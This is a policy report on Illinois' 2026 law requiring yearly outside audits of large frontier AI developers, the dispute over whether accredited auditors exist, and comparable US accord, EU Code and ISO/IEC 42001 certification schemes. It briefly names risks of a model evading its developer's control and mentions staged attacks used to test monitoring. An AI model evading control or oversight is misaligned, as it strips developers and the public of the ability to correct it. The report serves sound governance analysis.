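# Who could audit frontier AI models, and whether any auditor is accredited to do it

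## The claim that no one is accredited to audit frontier AI

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028. Several trade associations and a startup lobby opposed the audit clause in particular. They mainly objected that nobody in the United States holds a recognised qualification for auditing this kind of AI, and that the state had therefore ordered companies to buy a service that nobody could yet sell. Supporters replied that suitable firms already exist. Some of the disagreement comes from the particular meanings of words such as "audit", "accredited" and "frontier".

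### Models, developers and safety frameworks

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad set of data to produce general rather than specialised output, and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning or other material modifications. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold by the summer of 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

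Researchers sometimes define frontier models by capability instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, on the ground that capability is more directly related to risk than computing power is. Unlike the Illinois definition, this one stops covering a model as better ones appear.

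Only large frontier developers must be audited. A large frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It's Only the First Step* (Schweikert, 2026), published while the bill was before the legislature, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as examples.

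The auditor examines, in large part, the developer's own safety framework ("frontier AI framework" in the statute), a published account of how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Illinois defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of three kinds: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

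Several companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, before any law required them, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted twelve that had done so by May 2025. In a typical framework, the company sets a threshold by naming a capability that would make a model dangerous, says how it will test for that capability, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. Companies often rewrite these documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through four versions between February and May 2026, according to METR's index of such documents, *Published company policies*, and has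 since reached version 3.4.

### How an audit differs from an evaluation

An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do or tends to do. In an audit, an outsider examines whether a company meets stated criteria and writes a conclusion that other people can rely on.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator gives the model relevant tasks and measures how much help it provides. An auditor checks the company's records to see whether it ran the test on this model before release, used the method it had described, and applied the safeguards that the result called for. A company that fully follows a weak framework can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. If a company skips the promised test, it fails the audit even if its model happens to be harmless.

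The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, divides outside assessments in a similar way. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they investigate the model's safety using their own methods. Evaluation skills matter for both, because it is hard to judge whether someone else ran a test properly without knowing how to run one.

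Homewood and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of outside review of a framework. A compliance review assesses whether the company does what its framework commits it to do. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it would keep the risk down. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads the Illinois audit as a compliance review and calls it relatively modest for that reason.

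Some researchers use "audit" and "evaluation" differently. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, describes an audit as a formalised process for evaluating a model, based on a benchmark or similar test. For Brundage and colleagues, evaluation covers the study of organisations as well as models, and an audit combines it with verification, the checking of particular claims. A speaker who says that someone can or cannot "audit a frontier model" may therefore mean something quite different from the work that Illinois requires.

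### The exchange of May 2026

The sponsors of Senate Bill 315 announced it on 13 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5, and by 27 May it had cleared the House. Most of the bill followed laws that California and New York had passed in 2025, and its main addition was a yearly audit. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the bill in the Senate, defended the audit by arguing that reporting should come from outside a company rather than from within (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*).

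Jeremy Kudon said that no company in the United States is "actually accredited or credentialed" to audit generative or frontier models, according to The Center Square, a news service that covers state government. He also complained that the bill was unclear about what an audit would be based on.

Kudon is executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. The American Innovators Network (2026) lists more than 30 partners, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the data company Scale AI. Axios reported in *little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) that the group planned from the start to register as a lobby. In Schweikert's account of the Senate hearings, Kudon's broader argument against the audits was that they would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. The $500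 million revenue threshold exempts nearly all such companies for now. Kudon answered that this sum will seem small as the industry grows, and that companies that adapt existing models could fall under the definition of a frontier developer.

Scott Wisor (misspelled "Weiser" by The Center Square) answered him. Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. He said two kinds of organisation do the relevant work: boutique firms that only verify and evaluate AI, and the traditional auditors, "your Deloittes and KPMGs". Wisor also had a stake in the bill, because the Secure AI Project was one of the parties whose requests shaped its amendments, along with Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency.

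A year before Wisor, Homewood and colleagues had included both of Wisor's categories in a list of six kinds of firm that might check a developer's compliance with its framework. The list had the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as consultancies, law firms, security auditors and companies that audit AI products. They added a seventh option, in which two kinds of firm work together. For a company that wanted more than a minimal review, they suggested pairing one of the Big Four with an evaluation firm.

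Daniel Didech, the Democrat who carried the bill in the House, agreed with Wisor. According to The Center Square, he argued that several AI companies' support for the bill showed they were able and willing to work under it. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), in its account of the House vote, reports him saying that both the boutique firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to hire an auditor, endorsed the bill. Their endorsement is some evidence that they expect to find one, but it doesn't indicate which firm they have in mind or what that firm would have to show.

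Kudon's statement about credentials and Wisor's and Didech's statements about capacity could all be true, because several firms may be able to do the work even if no official body has recognised any of them as able to do it. Kudon's objection needs further steps to become an argument against the law, and the trade associations supplied most of them.

### The opponents' case in four premises

No single opponent set out the whole case in order. Put together from their testimony and letters, it has four premises.

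1. *No firm is accredited to audit frontier AI.* This is Kudon's claim. Accreditation here means formal recognition, by a body that checks auditors, that one of them is competent for a stated kind of work. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, went further. In testimony to a House committee on 26 May, NetChoice (2026) maintained that the field lacks the machinery for granting any such recognition: it has no broadly accepted certification standards, no licensing structures and no established oversight of would-be auditors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents communications and technology firms, repeated the point to the governor on 5 June in CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). The two groups used almost the same sentences, so their letters are better read as one assertion made twice than as two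 independent findings. The claim survived the signing of the law. In late July Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, reposted a Chicago Tribune column for an audience of accountants, under a summary line to the effect that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

2. *No recognised standard exists for such an audit.* All the main opponents made some version of this claim. The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and NetChoice replied that no standards body, regulator or industry group has written any for the safety of frontier models. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 US companies, most of them small, told Edly-Allen that there is no consensus on which standards auditors should follow (CTA (2026) sent the letter on 22 May). Ninia Linero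 of TechNet, another technology trade group, warned a Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them. NetChoice meant two things by a missing standard: that auditors have no agreed method, and that they have no agreed criteria against which to judge a company. To illustrate the second it cited vague legal terms, including a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". That ban does not appear in the section of the enrolled bill that auditors would check, and NetChoice dropped the passage from its later letter to the governor.

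3. *Developers therefore cannot hire anyone whose competence has been shown.* The bill calls for an auditor with "demonstrated competence". If no body grants a credential and no standard defines good work, the opponents reasoned, then a developer has no accepted way to show that the firm it picked is good enough. Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, put this to the governor as an impossible choice. Developers could try to hire auditors who do not exist, wrote Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or they could risk civil penalties of up to $3 million. CTA made a weaker claim, that a "sufficient market" of qualified auditors does not yet exist and that the necessary vendors are not widely available, which leaves room for a few. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had raised the opposite worry on 13 May. He saw nothing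 in the bill as it then stood to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor. Amendments in the following week set out who may do the work, but Linero thought that they had not settled the matter.

4. *A law should not require what nobody can yet buy.* On this ground Bos asked the governor to veto the bill or, failing that, to strike out the audit clause and keep the rest. CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia had decided to do, and to establish whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would hold them to account and whether it needs a licensing scheme. CTA preferred to wait and see how the California and New York laws worked. NetChoice was careful to say that its objection was not about time. It accepted that auditors "could eventually emerge", but it held that the bill gives them no path by which to do so, since nothing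 in it provides for certifying auditors or for writing the standards they would use. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which favours the law, disputes this premise more than the others. It regards the period before 2028, about eighteen months from the signing, as long enough for developers, regulators and auditors to prepare, and it expects the requirement itself to draw expertise and standards into the field.

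## What current rules require of an auditor

None of the three main sets of rules on outside review of frontier AI requires the reviewer to be accredited. The Illinois law requires "demonstrated competence". The European Union's code of practice lists qualifications that an external evaluator must have. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires only that the auditor or evaluator be independent and external. Kudon's statement that no US company is accredited for the work can therefore be true without anyone breaking these rules.

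### The Illinois audit clause

Some critics of Senate Bill 315 were objecting to earlier drafts. According to LegiScan's bill history, *IL SB0315*, the Senate adopted four amendments on 21 May 2026, and the House passed the result without further changes on 27 May, by 110 votes to none. The audit clause that became law is subsection 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act.

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever comes later. A company whose revenue first passes the threshold in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from about the beginning of April. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

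From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which will publish the names of those that have filed. The public should therefore know about a year before the audits begin which companies need an auditor.

Summaries of the law often misdescribe what the auditor examines. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, presents it as a requirement for audits of AI models, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* does the same in its title. The statute requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, and it does not oblige the auditor to test a model at all. Section 10 contains these duties:

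- The developer must publish a safety framework, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Among them are its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the risks from models that it uses internally, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
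- It must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- It must send the emergency management agency summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, about its management of that risk, or about its compliance with its framework.

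The developer chooses its own thresholds, so a dangerously high one is not a violation if the developer keeps to it.

Much of this work is comparing documents with records, but checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements also takes judgment. Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. To judge whether that statement is materially misleading, an auditor has to read the test results, decide whether the tests were hard enough to support the claim, and ask whether the company left anything out. Linero's complaint about "highly subjective determinations" is partly fair here. The Act excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor has to judge what the company could reasonably have believed on its evidence, not how dangerous the model is.

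The audit does not cover the Act's requirements that developers report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours and not retaliate against employees who report dangers, which are in other sections. An Illinois auditor covers incidents only indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. Section 17 is not quite consistent with this. It lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the Illinois one if the agency has designated the federal rule as equivalent, but to be designated, that rule must require outside audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

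The Act's only requirement for an auditor's qualifications is "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which must include experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm with no AI specialists on its permanent staff could therefore meet this part of the requirement if it had worked with outside specialists. That experience alone is probably not enough, since the firm must be competent to perform the audit as a whole.

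The Act does not define "demonstrated" or name anyone to whom the auditor must demonstrate competence. The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body approves auditors in advance. The attorney general could presumably argue in court afterwards that the firm was not competent, and that the developer had therefore not obtained the audit the law requires.

Accreditation would be useful evidence in such a dispute, but so would a record of earlier work, staff qualifications or a published method. This weakens the opponents' argument that developers cannot hire auditors of proven competence unless a credential exists. The opponents are right, however, that a developer cannot get a ruling in advance on whether a firm qualifies, and that it bears the risk of guessing wrong.

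The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean a specific body of rules for auditing financial statements, and the Act does not define the term or adapt it to AI.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. Shares are an obvious financial interest, but it is less clear whether an auditor has one if it earns most of its income from one developer or helped design the controls it now audits.

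The auditor is entitled to see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. For security, the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and bind the auditor to confidentiality. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor who wanted to rerun a safety test would have to persuade the developer that access to the model was reasonably necessary.

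The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to the developer's compliance procedures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has made senior people responsible for them and given those people real authority. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and the firm's procedures for managing them, and describe the method and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it to certify the results.

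The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It may keep them in place even if the agency or the attorney general asks for access to the report. Another section exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to obtain some.

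A developer that fails to have the audit done risks a civil penalty, which the Act caps at $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so an auditor who reports a deviation may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit against the client. The Act has no penalty for a careless auditor, and an unfavorable report does not stop a developer from releasing a model. The Act makes no exception for a developer that looks for a competent auditor and finds none.

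### The White House accord and its deadlines

Six companies have promised to hire an auditor a year before Illinois requires one. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an AI safety accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page accord describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

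Each company is to monitor its frontier models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside assessor then examines the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the people doing the monitoring, the internal team and the outside assessor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

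Under the accord, companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether their controls are working as intended. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the passage. This brief wording would let a company choose an accounting firm that reviews its records, or a technical firm that stages an attack to see whether the monitoring system detects it. Either would satisfy the accord, but the two would produce very different evidence.

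The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that it also leaves open what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai has a commercial interest, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry conditions, but the gap is real. Desai also asks for accreditation only "where appropriate", as one safeguard alongside disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent review of the assessor's work.

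No regulator can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could in time include qualifications for auditors. According to the text, the accord's measures may eventually become law. For now the accord cannot replace the Illinois audit, because Section 17 of the Illinois Act recognises only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, and a voluntary pledge appears to be none of these.

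The promises had no dates until 3 December 2026. The White House published some that evening, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments for each company (SpaceX now takes the place of xAI, which it owns):

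| What the company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Create its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

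The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor who starts on time may at first have little to check the company against, and could end up advising on the standards before assessing compliance with them. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

If all six companies name an auditor by the end of December, supporters of the Illinois law can point to firms that are willing to do the job and that developers are willing to hire. This would count against the claim that the service is impossible to buy. It would be weaker evidence that the firms are competent, because companies can meet the deadline without showing this.

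### The EU Code of Practice

The European rules are more specific about qualifications, but they cover evaluation and not the kind of audit that Illinois requires. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and others must show this another way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

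The safety and security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Besides running its own tests, the company must have independent external evaluators test the model for these risks.

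An evaluator is adequately qualified under the Code if it has significant expertise in the particular risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also have agreed to protect any commercially sensitive information it needs to see. The Code does not require accreditation, a licence or a minimum size.

These conditions fit evaluation better than the Illinois test fits auditing, because they require expertise in the particular risk being evaluated. A laboratory that excels at measuring a model's hacking ability does not thereby qualify to measure its knowledge of pathogens. In Illinois, general expertise in "the safety of frontier models" is enough for the technical part of the test. But unlike Illinois, the Code does not require a company to hire an auditor each year to check whether it has followed its own framework.

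A signatory may go without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk concerned, as an earlier model whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. The second is when the company cannot find adequately qualified evaluators. It must have begun looking early, and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Smaller companies may ask the Commission's AI Office for help.

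This exception answers the objection that Bos made in Illinois, that a law should not penalise a company for failing to hire someone who does not exist. The European drafters allowed for a shortage of qualified evaluators by waiving the requirement for a company that has searched properly without finding one. Illinois legislators could have done the same. But the exception gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to search half-heartedly or reject applicants on thin grounds. The company decides first whether an applicant is adequate, and the AI Office would have to dispute that decision afterwards. An Illinois developer, by contrast, faces a penalty if it hires nobody, so it may settle for a doubtful firm.

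### Audit clauses that failed in California and New York

Illinois adopted mandatory independent audits, which two larger states had considered and dropped. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. It also directed a state agency to issue binding requirements for those audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it selected models by their size and training cost rather than by how people would use them, so the veto is weak evidence about whether audits are workable.

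In 2025, California legislators tried again to require audits, with Senate Bill 53. One version would have started yearly audits in 2030, giving the market more than four years to develop, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required a yearly independent audit, but the enacted law does not.

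Both states kept disclosure requirements. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and say how far they used outside evaluators, but neither state requires them to let an outsider check their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the Illinois audit as a step beyond documents that developers write about themselves.

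The Illinois audit clause closely resembles the one in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047. Both require a yearly audit of compliance, a detailed assessment of internal controls and the signature of a lead auditor. Illinois left out the agency that would have written rules for auditors under the California bill. NetChoice's complaint that the law gives auditors no path to recognition is therefore a fair description of the Illinois text. The California bill shows one way legislators could have provided part of that path.

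### A ten-person firm under each set of rules

A hypothetical firm of ten people tests AI models. Seven are engineers who have measured models' hacking ability for two large developers, two are biologists who joined recently, and one runs the office. The firm owns no shares in any developer, no developer owns shares in it, and it has no accreditation.

In Illinois, the firm would have a good case on technical expertise, and its lack of accreditation would not disqualify it. Its record shows that it can test a model, but not that it can assess a company's internal controls or apply generally accepted auditing standards, whatever a court decides that term means for AI. The firm would probably qualify if it recruited an experienced auditor or worked with an accounting firm, the kind of partnership that Homewood and colleagues recommended. Otherwise, a developer that hired the firm would be taking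 a legal risk and would have to pay any penalty itself.

The firm's earlier work raises a separate problem. If one of the two developers hired it as an auditor, the firm might have to judge whether tests it had run itself fulfilled the promises in the developer's framework. The Illinois Act bans financial interests and requires disclosure of conflicts, but it does not expressly prohibit a firm from reviewing its own work.

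The firm qualifies easily under the White House accord because it is external and independent in the ordinary sense, and the accord allows either an evaluator or an auditor. A company could meet the deadline by hiring the firm before 31 December.

Under the EU Code, whether the firm qualifies depends on the risk. The engineers' experience should qualify it to evaluate a model's capacity for cyberattacks, if it has suitable information security and agrees to keep the developer's secrets. The biologists bring knowledge of pathogens, but the firm would still need experience in evaluating models, and a developer could reasonably ask whether experience with hacking tests is enough. The firm has no relevant record on loss of control or harmful manipulation, so the developer would have to look for other evaluators for those risks.

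Someone with no background in AI would not qualify as an auditor in Illinois or under the EU Code, because both require expertise. The published terms of the White House accord would not rule that person out.

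## What accreditation is, and how far it exists for AI

At least nine certifiers working in the United States are accredited to check how companies manage AI, but none appears to be accredited for the kind of audit that Illinois requires. Accreditation always covers a stated kind of work, so whether Kudon was right depends on what he meant by "accredited or credentialed to audit AI generative models or frontier models" (The Center Square, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026).

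### Accreditation, certification, licensing and registration

Accreditation is recognition that an auditor, laboratory or certifier is competent. The body that grants it first examines the applicant's staff, methods and records. A laboratory can be accredited to measure lead in toy paint, for example, but that accreditation would not cover testing whether the toys catch fire.

Certification is a statement by an outside body that a company, product or person meets a standard. The UL mark on an electric lamp, for example, comes from Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers vouched for their own products, according to James and Chase Malackowski's Chicago Tribune column on the Illinois audits. A certificate can also cover how an organisation works. EY CertifyPoint (2026), a certification business of the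 accounting firm EY, certifies that Google Cloud's procedures for developing software and supporting customers meet ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Google may not use this certificate to label its products.

A licence is permission from a public authority to do work that is illegal without it. Certified public accountants in the United States hold licences, despite the word "certified" in their title. A state board grants the licence and can take it away, and an accountant needs one to sign an audit opinion on a company's accounts.

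Registration is entry on a public list, and it need not involve any test of competence. For example, investment advisers register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but those that mention their registration in their client brochure must add that it does not imply a certain level of skill or training.

One firm can hold several kinds of recognition, but each qualifies it only for the work that recognition covers. Schellman, a compliance firm in Tampa, Florida, describes itself as an accounting firm, an ISO certifier, an assessor of payment card security and an assessor under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services (Schellman, 2024).

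Unlike a licence, accreditation is usually optional. A-LIGN, another US compliance firm, was not yet accredited to certify AI management when it issued its first such certificate, to the AI video company Synthesia. Once accredited, A-LIGN announced that Synthesia and its other customers would now have accredited certification.

The Malackowskis point out that Illinois has created no "license, certification, registry or board" for AI auditors. These would have different effects. A licence would keep unqualified firms out of the market, while a registry might only list the firms offering audits. Accreditation would give developers evidence of a firm's competence without barring other firms from the work. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a commercial interest in AI auditing becoming a recognised profession.

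### The chain behind an AI management certificate

An accredited certificate for AI management involves three organisations. Each follows standards that two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish jointly.

1. An accreditation body checks certifiers. In the United States the most prominent for this work is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a non-governmental body that belongs to the American National Standards Institute. Another US accreditation body, A2LA, is best known for its work with laboratories. The standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, covers their impartiality, the competence of their assessors, and their procedures for granting and withdrawing accreditation. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another.
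2. A certifier, such as Schellman, applies to the accreditation body. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the rules the certifier must meet. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any kind of management system, ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that deal with AI, and ANAB has a further rule of its own.
3. The certifier audits a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and issues a certificate if the company meets it.

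ANAB examined the certification policies, procedures and performance of Sensiba, a US accounting firm, and reviewed how the firm carried out audits. It can later suspend a certifier or withdraw its accreditation. ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* lists suspensions and withdrawals separately, so a customer can check a certifier's current status. The Illinois Act provides no comparable way to remove a poor auditor.

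The American accreditation chain is private, and ANAB has competitors. A-LIGN's *Quality Accreditation Matters* lists ANAB, the International Accreditation Service (IAS) and UAF as three major US bodies that accredit certifiers in this field, and argues that some accreditation bodies are better than others. A-LIGN has a reason to praise ANAB, which accredited it, but the concern about quality is sound, because a certifier that can choose its accreditation body can look for a lenient one.

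ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, defines an AI management system as the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the main components a company needs: a systematic way to identify and reduce AI risks, rules for handling data, protection against security threats, and an assessment of how its AI systems affect individuals, groups and society.

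The standard contains a checklist of controls but "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The company decides which of the listed controls apply to it and records its reasons in a statement of applicability. Two companies selling similar chatbots could both get the certificate even if, after equally well documented assessments, one concluded that its chatbot needed a filter for questions about pathogens and the other concluded that its chatbot didn't.

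A certifier normally reviews the company's documents first, then checks a sample of the company's activities to see whether staff do what the documents say. It returns every year for a shorter surveillance audit and repeats the full audit every three years. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

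The earliest AI certifiers qualified before the specialised rules for their work were final, which bears on the opponents' claim that auditors cannot start work until recognised standards exist. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. ANSI reported that fifteen certifiers had applied before any had finished the process, and Schellman announced the first accreditation that September. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers themselves, did not come out until 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

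ANAB accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 about nine months after the standard was published. A scheme for auditing safeguards against catastrophic risk would probably take longer, because ANAB was adding AI to a system that already covered quality management and information security, and nobody has yet written a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 for catastrophic risk.

### Which firms hold the accreditation

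At least eight certifiers have announced accreditation from ANAB for ISO/IEC 42001. A-LIGN, Sensiba and Perry Johnson Registrars, all American firms, gained it after Schellman. The US arm of the German testing company DEKRA followed in November 2025, according to DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025). Armanino, one of the largest US accounting firms, gained the accreditation through a subsidiary that December. DQS (2026), a certifier with offices in Frankfurt and Chicago, followed in February 2026, and BSI (2026), the British standards company, in March 2026. BSI already held the same accreditation from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies.

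A ninth firm, Mastermind, holds accreditation from IAS. It issued the certificate for the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Microsoft (2025).

This count relies on the firms' own announcements, so it is a minimum and would not reflect a later suspension. The firms are accounting firms, compliance firms and general certifiers. None is a specialist evaluation firm like METR or Apollo Research.

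### Which developers hold certificates

Several large AI developers have had their management systems certified, though the certificates cover different parts of their businesses:

- AWS's certificate came from Schellman, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*. In November 2024 it covered four services. One was Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. The others were a business assistant and two tools that extract text from documents and speech.
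- Google Cloud announced an accredited certificate in December 2024, in a post by Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. Google now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified.
- Microsoft followed its Copilot certificate with one for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.
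- IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite family of open-source language models, as Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, describe it.
- Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

Microsoft's certificate covers only Microsoft's management system, so it doesn't show a customer who uses an OpenAI model through Azure how OpenAI trained the model or tested it for dangerous capabilities. Google's certification may be limited in the same way, since its list names products that deliver Gemini models to customers but doesn't mention Google DeepMind, the division that develops them.

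The evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists independent security and privacy audits of its business products, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards, all concerning security and privacy. StackPosture, an unattributed website that tracks companies' compliance claims, recorded in June 2026 that OpenAI had the certificate. OpenAI's own pages are better evidence, though they may not list every certificate the company holds.

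### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic's certification is an example of the full process. ANAB accredited Schellman, and Schellman's certification company then audited Anthropic's AI management system and issued a certificate. Anthropic announced the certificate less than four months after Schellman's accreditation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry group's public register, also records the certification.

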